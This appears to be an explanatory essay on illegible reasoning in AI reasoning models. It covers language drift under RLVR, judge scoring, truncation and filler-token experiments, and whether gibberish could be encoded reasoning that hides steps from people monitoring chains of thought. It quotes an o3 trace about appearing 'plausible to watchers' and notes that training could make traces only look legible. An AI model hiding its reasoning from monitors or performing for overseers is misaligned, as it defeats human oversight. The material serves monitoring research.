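# Do reasoning models use the illegible parts of their reasoning traces?

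## What illegible reasoning is and what using it would mean

Illegible reasoning is text in a reasoning model's working that a competent reader cannot follow, even in context. Reasoning models are AI language models that write out long working before they answer. Most of this working is ordinary prose and algebra, but in some models parts of it drift into odd vocabulary, broken grammar or gibberish. The model then returns to clear language and gives an answer, which is often correct. Researchers disagree about what the illegible text does. It may hold steps of the solution in a form that only the model can read, or it may be a useless by-product of training. This matters because AI developers read the working, or have another model read it, to spot misbehaviour early.

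### Tokens, traces and the reward

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model uses these probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

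A model can do only a limited amount of computing in one cycle. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the remedy to writing down your working in a hard maths problem. The model does the first part, writes down the intermediate result, and uses it as input for the next part. The text it writes before the final answer is its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. A trace helps in two distinct ways, by storing results and by giving the model more cycles to compute in before it answers.

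A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such a trace. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 describes the training as reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program scores the final answer, for instance by checking it against the known solution of a maths problem, but doesn't score the trace.

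The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published a recipe of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train its model R1-Zero, it sampled 16 attempts at each question and rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags, with no other constraint on the reasoning. It then adjusted each reward by subtracting the average of the 16 rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and all have the tags in place, a right attempt gets about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. That number applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a stray word in a successful trace as much as the line of algebra that solved the problem. This training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also led to what DeepSeek-AI called poor readability, and to traces that mixed English and Chinese.

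Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the reason into a formula. Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the correct answer. RLVR raises the probability of y given x, which is

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

The sum runs over every possible trace z, so training does not reward the wording of the trace itself. Two wordings that lead to the right answer equally often earn the same reward, even if only one is good English. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the statistical distance (the KL divergence) between human language and the model's output. They prove that under RLVR this distance can grow without limit while the expected reward never falls. Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example texts, the distance has a finite limit.

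This theorem shows what the reward permits, but not how far any real model will drift. It also omits DeepSeek-AI's penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. That penalty was small, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the model. The reward does affect wording indirectly. Wordings that lead to wrong answers earn less reward, so the model is free to drift only among wordings that work.

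### Four kinds of odd text

People who write about strange traces often have quite different things in mind, and some of these are perfectly readable.

Clipped notes are the mildest kind, unusual but still legible. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, the best-known study of the subject, gives this example from a coding task: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on traces from the model DeepSeek V3.2, looks at puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As a trace gets longer, the model drops verbs and the spaces after commas, and shortens "Dog" to "Dg". This shorthand doesn't save tokens, so it isn't the start of a compressed private language. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a 92-token passage of the shorthand came to 89 tokens with the full words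 put back. The essay's explanation is that the model imitates the way people write hasty notes, which seems right for this case.

Language mixing looks stranger to a reader who knows only one of the languages. In the same essay, DeepSeek V3.2 uses 至少 ("at least") in an English sentence, where it fits. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people do this all the time, and they doubt that it counts as drift in their sense. A comment under the essay quotes OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which 0.55% of the tokens in the trace were in a non-Latin script, against 0.016% for GPT-5. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that these words often made sense in context, though they became more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. Mixed language is therefore mostly legible to a competent reader, if "competent" includes knowing the languages or being able to look up the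 words.

Whether a recurring odd word counts as illegible depends on the passage. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) quotes a trace in which OpenAI's model o3 wrote "we also want to appear plausible to watchers". "Watchers" is a little odd, but it plainly refers to people who might be checking. 1a3orn also quotes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and doubts that text like this could be thought at all. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) similarly distinguish "watchers" or "scoreboard", which carry a meaning, from words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in degenerate passages.

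Another kind of illegible reasoning is token soup, which consists of near-random strings from the model's vocabulary. In Jose's study, DeepSeek's R1 produced the unreadable "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" while working on a chemistry question. A few words later, the same passage includes "thus answer a 2", and the model did answer 2, so even token soup can contain something legible.

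An ordinary setting called the sampling temperature can produce token soup. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If a sensible token scores five points above a senseless one, it is about 148 times as likely to be chosen at temperature 1 (e to the power 5), but only about 12 times as likely at temperature 2 and about 1,265 times as likely at 0.7. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and each senseless token stays in the text from which the model continues. DeepSeek-AI lowered the temperature to 0.7 in a late stage of training R1 because higher values led to incoherent text. A badly configured server can also garble a trace, and critics of Jose's study suspect that this happened there.

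### Scoring illegibility

Nobody can read tens of thousands of traces by hand, so researchers have another language model, called the judge, grade how illegible the passages are. Jose cut each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each one. In his sample chunks, all from one chemistry question, the text graded 1 is fluent and the text graded 3 is somewhat condensed. The chunk graded 5 includes the words "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where "benz Sibelius" appears in place of "benzyne", an error a chemist could still correct. Jose thinks text graded above 5 becomes hard to monitor. Since each grade covers about 5,000 characters, a chunk with a bad grade can still contain a lot of readable text.

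Other papers use "legibility" to mean different things. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning shorter, has three judge models estimate what percentage of a response is "illegible or task-irrelevant" and reports the average, so a readable digression counts just as gibberish does. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility, which is whether a human can read and follow the trace, from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) criticize the field for defining legibility inconsistently and propose a measure that doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. They give a weaker model the first part of a trace and record whether it can reach the right answer from there. A trace in flawless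 English scores badly if it skips steps that the weaker model needed.

Judge scores are useful only as a first filter. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports that different judge models disagree about the same text. Even with better judges, the scores would describe how a passage reads, not what it does. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether judge models could pick out the important steps in a model's reasoning by reading them. They defined a step's importance as the change in expected reward from including it, and estimated that change by having the model finish the problem many times. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the estimates allowed. This suggests that failing to understand a step is also weak evidence that the step doesn't matter.

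So researchers intervene on the text instead, usually with a prefill. The experimenter places chosen text at the start of the model's trace, and the model continues as if it had written that text itself. This text can be an edited version of an earlier trace, and the experimenter can either let the model reason further or require an immediate answer. Jose cut off traces from QwQ, an open reasoning model, at the point where chunks began to score 6 or more, then required an immediate answer. Accuracy fell heavily.

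### Four senses of "use"

Jose concluded from this drop that the illegible portions are useful to the model. A commenter on his write-up objected to the word "useful", arguing that a model may do worse merely because an edited trace looks unfamiliar, and that making a trace look familiar is not what anyone means by useful. 1a3orn had already suggested asking separately whether odd text is useful and whether it is thought, since a walk can help a person who is stuck on a problem without being a step in the solution.

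"The model uses this text" can in fact mean at least four things, and each calls for a different comparison.

1. **Removal.** Taking the text out lowers this model's accuracy. To test it, compare the model's answers from the same trace with and without the passage.
2. **Content.** The text carries information that the answer depends on, such as an intermediate result. Here the comparison is with a passage of the same length that is just as familiar to the model and lacks the information.
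3. **Room.** The tokens give the model more cycles to compute in, whatever they say. This needs a comparison between meaningless tokens and no tokens, for a model that is used to both.
4. **Advantage.** The model does better with the text than it would with readable text in its place. Deleting anything is beside the point here; the rival is a version of the model that keeps its trace readable.

Careful people sometimes confuse whether illegible text helps at all with whether it helps more than readable text would. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran part of Jose's experiment on a different server and wrote that the illegible text in the original run "was not helping the model reach the right answer". Jose replied that such text might well help and still be worse than readable reasoning. Nostalgebraist had meant that it didn't help compared with what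 the model could achieve in readable text, and had not tested what happens when the illegible passage is left out.

An invented example shows how much the senses of "use" can differ. A model that multiplies numbers has, through some accident of training, ended nearly all its successful traces with "lantern parish lantern". For 17 × 24, it writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and the sum is 408, then "lantern parish lantern", and then answers 408. It gets 95% of such problems right. When a researcher deletes the phrase from every trace and asks for the answer straight away, accuracy falls to 80%, so the model uses the phrase according to the removal test. Accuracy falls because the model has rarely been trained on a finished trace without the phrase, and it sometimes treats the working as incomplete and answers 340.

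The phrase still fails the content test. It is identical for every problem, so it can't indicate whether the answer is 408 or 391, though it may signal the model to stop and answer. To test for room, the researcher first trains the model briefly on two sets of traces, one with the phrase replaced by the same number of neutral tokens and one with the phrase deleted. Accuracy returns to 95% in both conditions, so the extra cycles were not helping. The phrase also fails the advantage test, because an otherwise identical model that ends its traces with "so the answer is 408" also scores 95%. The whole loss in accuracy was an off-distribution effect, meaning that it occurred because the edited trace was unfamiliar to the model.

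Small changes to the story would reverse these conclusions. Suppose the model wrote "parish" instead of 68, and used other words for other products. The phrase would then be encoded reasoning, because it would contain a number that the model could read but a human couldn't. Or suppose the model didn't write out the final addition but did it internally while producing the three words, and any other three words would have worked as well. That would be filler computation. In either case, the researcher who deletes the phrase could see accuracy fall from 95% to 80%, the same drop as before.

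## The case that models use the illegible text

The main evidence that models use illegible text is the truncation experiment on QwQ in Jose's study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose concluded that models get some use out of illegible text, but probably no more than they would from plain language. Later reruns undermined his results for another model, DeepSeek's R1, but did not repeat the experiment on QwQ.

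### The models and their traces

Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. He removed the usual answer choices to make the questions harder, so his accuracy figures aren't comparable with published GPQA-Diamond scores. A grading model marked each answer correct, partially correct or incorrect.

Ten of the 14 were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. Jose classed the other four as non-reasoning models. They were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, and two distilled models, which DeepSeek-AI trained to imitate R1's output.

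Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, and always returned to legible text afterwards. The average illegibility score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ, against roughly 3.3 for the distilled models. Scores varied a lot between traces, with a standard deviation of 2.13 for R1, and Jose estimates that both R1 and QwQ wrote fairly legible traces about half the time. He treats Qwen3 as a special case because Alibaba trained it on clean example traces at two stages, one of them after a round of reinforcement learning.

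Jose thinks reinforcement learning caused the illegibility. DeepSeek-AI built R1 and R1-Zero on top of DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text in his tests. A reasoning model's size had little to do with whether its traces became illegible.

The comparison between V3 and R1 is now much weaker evidence. When other people reran R1 on a different server, the gibberish disappeared, and Jose accepted that a bad server setup had probably contaminated his results. There is still independent reason to connect reinforcement learning with unreadable traces, because DeepSeek-AI reported them in R1-Zero. The QwQ results have held up better than those for R1. In the rerun in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, the same judge model scored QwQ's traces as about as illegible as before, or possibly more so.

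In Jose's data, the beginning of a trace was usually very legible, and the illegible passages came mostly towards the end. He suggests that earlier training leaves a model with a strong initial tendency to write ordinary prose, and that each further token can move it a little further from the kind of text where that tendency holds. He compares this with training models to refuse harmful requests, which often mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply. He doubts that the models just become incoherent in long texts, because the same model becomes perfectly coherent again as soon as it writes the final answer, when the preceding text is longest.

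### Cutting the trace where it becomes illegible

Illegible text that appears late in a trace and then gives way to a clear answer may or may not help the model reach that answer. Jose tested whether it does in QwQ. If QwQ did all its useful thinking in the legible parts of a trace, then those parts alone should let it answer about as well as the full trace does.

1. He took a trace that QwQ had already written, with GPT-4o's grade for each 5,000-character chunk. Most traces came to between 5 and 10 chunks.
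2. He cut the trace where chunks began to score 6 or more, and discarded everything from there on.
3. He prefilled a new run of QwQ with the part that was left, without rewording any of it, and closed the reasoning section so that the model had to give its final answer at once.

Suppose a trace has eight chunks graded 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 4 and 7. Jose's procedure cuts it after the fifth chunk, so QwQ has to answer from the first 25,000 characters. The 15,000 characters removed include the seventh chunk, which scored only 4. Jose cut at a single point because illegibility tends to increase as a trace goes on, so most of the text after the first bad chunk should also be bad.

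He made QwQ answer immediately because, when he let it keep reasoning from the cut, it very often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed. It would then have been answering from that new text, so its accuracy would have been poor evidence of how well it could do without the original.

With the truncated traces, incorrect answers increased by 36%. Jose does not state whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. If QwQ had been wrong on 40 questions out of 100 with its full traces (an invented figure), a relative increase would bring that to about 54, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 76. The loss is substantial either way, and Jose took it to imply that the illegible portions are useful to the model.

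He expected the edit itself to do some damage, because QwQ would not have produced a truncated trace. As a rough guide to how much, he cited earlier work in which training a model on paraphrased traces lowered its performance by about 3 to 4%. By that comparison, the 36% drop looks far too large to be just a side effect of the edit. But the comparison is loose, because the model in the earlier work could get used to the paraphrases during training, and QwQ was not trained on truncated traces.

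QwQ may also have done badly because the cut removed useful, readable text at the start of a large chunk that scored 6. To check, Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results, so readable text just before the gibberish probably doesn't explain the drop. Readable text after the gibberish still could, because smaller chunks only change where the cut falls. They might even move it earlier, since a short burst of nonsense could leave a mostly clear 5,000-character chunk with a passable grade, while the same burst would fill a 500-character chunk and trigger the cut.

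Cutting the trace mid-sentence might also confuse the model. Jose said he would be surprised if this caused the result, because the text usually no longer had well-defined sentences by the point where he cut it.

Readers of the write-up objected mainly that truncation removes any sensible reasoning later in the trace along with the nonsense. One guessed that QwQ would lose little accuracy if a capable model removed only the nonsensical words. Jose agreed that something like this was going on, and expected that experiment to show a smaller drop than his own. But he still expected a drop too large to be explained by the unfamiliarity of the edited text, at least for traces as illegible as those of OpenAI's o3, because the useful words are hard to find. When he asked a Claude model to explain one of these passages, it only reported being confused. The models he tried either missed the words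 that mattered or flagged a great many that didn't. If he is right, removing everything that looks like nonsense will sometimes remove words the reasoning model uses.

The truncation test used QwQ, according to both Jose and *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, so the faulty R1 server doesn't directly affect its result, even though the study's most quoted samples of gibberish come from R1. After conceding the point about R1, Jose wrote in a comment under *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* that he still found the truncation result interesting. He thought the Qwen results depended less on the choice of server, though he wasn't confident of that. The rerun of QwQ supports him on the servers, but it involved generating and grading new traces and did not repeat the truncation. In the rerun, the judge also tended to give worse scores to traces containing Chinese, even where the Chinese made sense,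 so some of what Jose cut may have been legible to anyone who reads both English and Chinese.

The 36% is reasonable evidence that the later part of QwQ's traces, as a whole, matters to its answers. It is weaker evidence that the illegible words in that part matter, and it doesn't show whether the result comes from the text's content, the extra room it gives the model for computation, or an off-distribution effect.

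### Harder questions and repeated attempts

Reasoning models also wrote less legible traces on harder questions. Trace length would explain part of this, because harder questions tend to produce longer traces, which tend to be less legible. Jose therefore adjusted the scores for length, and the pattern remained.

Illegible traces could be more common on hard questions because models fall back on illegible text when they need it, or because difficulty itself makes a model's output less stable, so that a hard question produces both a wrong answer and a muddled trace. Jose doesn't put much weight on the finding. It mainly complicates comparisons between legible and illegible traces, since the illegible ones will come disproportionately from hard questions and will look worse for that reason alone.

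Jose's next analysis avoids this problem by comparing different attempts at the same question. He drew 100 samples from QwQ for each question and measured the correlation between how legible the trace was and whether the answer was correct. In the write-up he describes doing this for every question in the dataset, which would be 19,800 traces, but in a later comment he recalls using 100 questions, which would be 10,000. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of r = 0.061, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

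A correlation of this size has little practical importance. If QwQ gets a question right half the time, a trace one standard deviation from average legibility would differ from the average trace by about 3 percentage points in its chance of being correct (0.061 times 0.5, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome at even odds).

The mix of positive and negative correlations across questions may be due to chance. With 100 samples per question, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so values of 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction would appear on many questions even if legibility made no difference to any of them. Some questions may really favour one kind of trace, but only correlations well outside that range would show it. The average correlation of 0.061 is more precise because it draws on many questions. If 100 questions contributed, its standard error would be about 0.01,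 and the relationship would probably be real but very weak.

Jose inferred that illegible reasoning isn't generally more efficient or effective than natural language. This inference concerns advantage, one of the four senses of "use". The evidence on advantage is better than the evidence on the other three because it doesn't depend on edited traces. QwQ wrote all of these traces itself, so it never had to work from unfamiliar text.

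This is still only a correlation, and trace length could be distorting it. Within a single question, QwQ may write a long trace because it has gone wrong and is trying to recover. Long traces contain more illegible text, so illegible text would be associated with failure even if it helped the model recover. That association could offset the benefit of the illegible text and leave a correlation near zero.

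A commenter who had rerun Jose's code found signs that length matters, although in the other direction. The commenter prefilled QwQ with entire traces, including the illegible parts, generated several answers from each, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's average on the same question without any prefill. Traces that were more illegible led to more correct answers, but the effect went away once the commenter controlled for the length of the reasoning. This is consistent with Jose's view that illegibility brings no advantage of its own. The commenter never wrote up the experiment because they were unsure whether the judge's scores measured illegibility well enough.

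### Jose's three explanations

Jose considered three hypotheses about what the illegible text is, and used the drop after truncation and the near-zero correlation to choose between them.

The simplest explanation is that the text is a meaningless artifact. An unstable reinforcement learning run might leave a model that occasionally produces near-random text. Jose rejected the strong form of this hypothesis because, if the text did nothing, removing it in the truncation experiment shouldn't have hurt QwQ so much. He left room for a weaker form, in which a few words in an illegible passage are useful and the rest are not. His example is an o3 trace that consists mostly of words like "disclaim" and "illusions" but also contains "watchers". The whole passage looks like noise unless the reader knows from o3's other traces that "watchers" is important.

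Jose calls the other extreme complex steganography. Steganography usually means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text, but Jose uses the term for a model that learns to compress information into its odd wording, or to reason in concepts that don't translate easily into human language. This is a form of encoded reasoning, and it would be the most worrying of the three for anyone who relies on reading traces.

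He thought it unlikely. If QwQ had found a better medium than English, it should have got more answers right when using it, but it didn't. Consistent steganography would also go beyond anything researchers had seen in other reasoning models. Claude models reached top performance at the time with legible reasoning, so a model evidently doesn't need a private language to do well.

These are good arguments against a private language that works better than English, but weaker ones against a language that is only as good. QwQ's odd words could carry intermediate results, as a student's shorthand carries notes, without making it more accurate than plain English would. The correlation would then be near zero. Jose assumes that a model would develop a code only if the code gave it an advantage. But RLVR doesn't reward the wording of a trace, so a code that works as well as English could arise by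 drift. The main point against this possibility is that nobody in these exchanges had decoded such a passage and shown a result inside it.

The remaining explanation, which Jose favoured, is vestigial reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole successful trace, including tokens that helped only by preparing the model for its next step. In Jose's account, the illegible tokens contain no reasoning themselves but may trigger cycles of computation in which useful reasoning happens. Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the term, used it for text that is useless to the trained model, so he objected to Jose's phrase "vestigially useful". Jose's version is closer to filler computation, except that a particular token might also cue a particular step.

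The hypothesis that the illegible text contains cues fits Jose's results fairly well. Removing the cues would hurt accuracy, as truncation did. Writing them in nonsense instead of English would bring no benefit, which matches the correlation. He thinks the hypothesis also weakly predicts more illegibility on harder questions, because they involve more steps and so need more cues.

He also suggested why the cues would become illegible. At most points in a trace, the next token is nearly certain, such as the second half of a familiar word. At a few points, many continuations are plausible, for instance where the model could either check its work or try another method. Entropy measures this uncertainty. Jose cites research in which reinforcement learning worked better when the updates ignored the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. In that research, tokens that moved the model from one line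 of reasoning to another mattered most, and tokens that completed a line already under way mattered least. Heavy training might therefore concentrate on the tokens that connect lines of reasoning and neglect the words around them.

Jose did not test this mechanism experimentally. It plausibly explains why training would fail to protect the surrounding words, but it is less clear why those words would change if training mostly leaves them alone. They might change as a side effect of updates aimed at other tokens, but that is also a guess.

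Jose concluded that reinforcement learning probably does produce meaningful illegible reasoning, but that this reasoning may not be much more effective than legible reasoning. If so, a developer could train a model to write readable traces without losing much performance. Jose counted the Claude models as evidence for this, though he noted that they gained less from writing out their reasoning than other leading models did, and so may have had less of the training that causes illegibility. He also warned that training a model to write legible traces could teach it to make them look good in other ways, without a matching change in its actual thinking.

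## The case that the extra tokens matter and the words do not

Illegible words that mean nothing to a model could still help it by giving it more computation, an effect called filler computation. Jose comes close to this view in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* when he describes tokens "sequentially triggering separate forward passes where reasoning happens". A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token. Meaningless tokens can give the model more forward passes to reason in, but they can't make that reasoning sequential.

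### What an extra token adds

Today's language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, about 60 in DeepSeek V3, and it builds a column of intermediate results above each token, one result per layer. Write h(i, ℓ) for the result at token i and layer ℓ, and F for the operation that a layer performs. Then

h(i, ℓ) = F_ℓ( h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1) )

In a single forward pass, each layer uses the results of the layer below at the same token and at earlier ones, and no results pass back down to a lower layer. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps the pass can complete, however many tokens the text contains.

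The model gets past this limit by writing. The top of one column determines the next token, which enters at the bottom of the next column. If the model writes "11" because it has worked out 11, the next column can use all its layers to build on that result. A dot that the model would have written anyway carries no result forward, and neither does a token drawn at random. In a 60-layer model, a hundred dots add a hundred columns that can work in parallel, but the longest possible chain of dependent operations stays at 60. If the model instead chooses those hundred tokens based on earlier results, the chain can reach 6,060 operations, or 101 passes of 60 layers each.

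*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) treats blank tokens as a chain of thought restricted to one symbol. It proves that transformers of fixed depth with enough blanks solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of components that grows at most polynomially with the input. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) calls the extra capacity "wider" computation and contrasts it with a written chain of thought, which lets a transformer solve the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

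### Three additions

A model can do parts of a sum in parallel rather than one step at a time. To add 17 + 25 + 38 + 46, it can compute 17 + 25 = 42 at one token position and 38 + 46 = 84 at another, then add those results in a later layer to get 126. Filler dots could help by providing the extra position.

The additions become dependent if each total determines what to add next. For example, a puzzle could start at 4 and require three additions, each time adding the number that a table lists next to the current total. If the table lists 5 next to 4, 2 next to 9, and 7 next to 11, the totals are 9, 11 and 18. A small model whose layers can do only two of these additions per pass would get only as far as 11 if it had to answer immediately.

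A hundred dots don't get the model to 18 by the same method, because every dot's column starts from the same puzzle and also reaches 11 near the top, where no layers remain to use it. Writing "11" solves the problem because the next pass can do the last addition. Writing "marble" also works if the model writes "marble" when the total is 11 and other words for other totals. But then "marble" is encoded reasoning, and replacing it with a dot removes the total the model needs to reach the answer.

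Dots can help a little on this puzzle. The spare columns could work out the last addition for every total in the table, so that the final column only has to select the result for 11. Tricks like this let a fixed number of layers handle a few more steps, but a long enough puzzle will still have too many.

So if an illegible passage works through more dependent steps than one pass can handle, the choice of words in it must carry results forward rather than serve as filler. The same is true of Jose's triggering tokens if they work in sequence. Filler could still play a smaller part in a partly readable trace, where the readable text may carry the chain of results while the gibberish in between lets the model recall several facts or compare several cases at once.

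### Experiments with meaningless tokens

In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler dots before the answer than without them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that transformers can benefit from filler. They trained a tiny four-layer model from scratch on 3SUM, a puzzle that asks whether any three items in a list of digit groups add up to zero in every digit, counting modulo 10. The model can check the triples independently, so the puzzle suits parallel work. On lists of 12 items, models that answered at once got 66%, close to guessing, and models with a row of dots got 100%.

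Teaching models to use the dots was hard, though. The successful models had also trained on written steps that split the puzzle into independent sums of pairs. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%, no better than answering at once. Pfau and colleagues also tried written steps that depended on earlier results, which they call instance-adaptive computation and consider typical of human reasoning. In eight of nine training runs, models trained on these steps couldn't use the dots. They concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

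Several later models do benefit from extra tokens. Three studies had models answer without written reasoning, either directly or after a fixed sequence such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions that chain facts together, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used sums of facts and small systems of equations. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems.

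| Model | Task | Accuracy without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three chained facts | 18% | 34% | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31% | 61% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | Systems of equations | 31% | 46% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | Multi-step arithmetic | 23.4% | 22.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-step arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
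| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |

Kimi K2.5 is the most relevant of these because it is a reasoning model, tested with its reasoning switched off. Its accuracy also improved when it wrote the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues told it not to reason in words and showed it examples, and it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

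The gains on chained facts don't contradict the limit on depth, since two or three steps fit easily within a large model's layers. Every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four chained facts, but Opus 4.5 probably had trouble recalling the facts rather than reaching the depth limit. When he put the facts for each step into the prompt as tables and repeated the material, Opus 4.5 got more than 75% of four-step questions right.

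Brauer and colleagues also used a method that translates a model's intermediate results into the tokens they most resemble. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. To test whether the model used these results, they took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different hidden values, and copied the internal states at the dots from the first problem into the second. The first problem's answer then rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's candidates, although the model gave that answer only 6.4% of the time.

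They also compared dots with written working. When the model wrote out its working, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. The comparison was visual and covered only one task, but the result is what one would expect if dots give the model more positions to compute in but no more sequential steps.

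Even in these experiments, the choice of filler made a difference. On one task, DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from around 90% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. In one test of Qwen3-235B, they prevented the filler tokens from reading any earlier text, including the question, and the filler still helped. The model cannot have worked on the question at those tokens, so some of the benefit of filler comes from something else, perhaps a change in how the model spreads its attention.

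There is also little evidence so far that reinforcement learning teaches models to benefit from filler. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers and let it choose its own filler. On multiplication, it settled within about 30 training steps on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet. These words raised the share of problems where at least one of eight attempts was right by only about one percentage point, and no advantage from filler lasted when they tested the trained model. The experiment covered one model on artificial tasks, but it shows that training can make a model strongly favour particular words that barely help it.

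### Replacing and shuffling whole traces

All these models worked without a reasoning trace. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let models write their full reasoning and then altered it. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any procedure with a fixed number of passes can reach. If a finished trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or the question repeated, the model can't score above the ceiling, however it was trained. The proof is that inserting the replacement and producing an answer is itself a procedure with a fixed number of passes. This holds whether or not the original trace was readable, so it also covers gibberish.

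Their cleanest test used a task that amounts to combining a list of rotations, where the order matters and there are 60 possible results. Small models trained to write out each intermediate result were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced these intermediate results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

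A drop in accuracy like this doesn't prove that a task needs written steps. Models trained to do addition modulo 60 with written working also fell to chance without it, but they had never learned to do the task any other way. Models trained to do the same task with no working solved it perfectly.

He and colleagues then edited the traces of four open reasoning models on mathematics problems and made each model answer immediately. Replacing the trace with filler lowered the models' scores on the MATH-500 benchmark by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and by 69 on the 2025 one. The researchers tried four replacements that did not depend on the trace's content, and the results were within 11 points of each other.

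Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the trace did, to 0% on AIME and 33.3% on MATH-500, even though 33% to 45% of the shuffled traces still contained the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-32B's traces on the 2024 AIME, the model got 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0% of the problems right. The part they kept already contained the answer in 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of cases.

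These numbers show that a reasoning model's trace is not all filler. They are much weaker evidence about illegible passages, because the edits affected readable and unreadable text alike. The close match in the truncation figures also suggests that a model forced to answer immediately mostly relies on an answer already in the trace, which may explain some of QwQ's accuracy loss in Jose's truncation test.

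### What should happen to the illegible words

If illegible words are filler, replacing each illegible token with a dot while leaving the readable text alone should lower accuracy only a little, and so should shuffling the illegible words among themselves. Deleting them should lower it more, because that also removes the computation the model does at those token positions. In a comment on Jose's write-up, Caleb Biddulph proposed using dots for this reason, along with retraining the model so that it gets used to them. Without retraining, replacing even true filler might lower accuracy somewhat, because some models react badly to unfamiliar sequences.

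Gibberish late in a long trace could still give the model useful extra computation, even though QwQ has usually written thousands of tokens by the time its text degenerates. Brauer and colleagues found that the benefit of filler levels off and eventually declines as the filler gets longer, but they also found that filler placed before the question didn't help at all. The computation at each token can use only what comes before it, so only tokens written after a result can help the model work on it.

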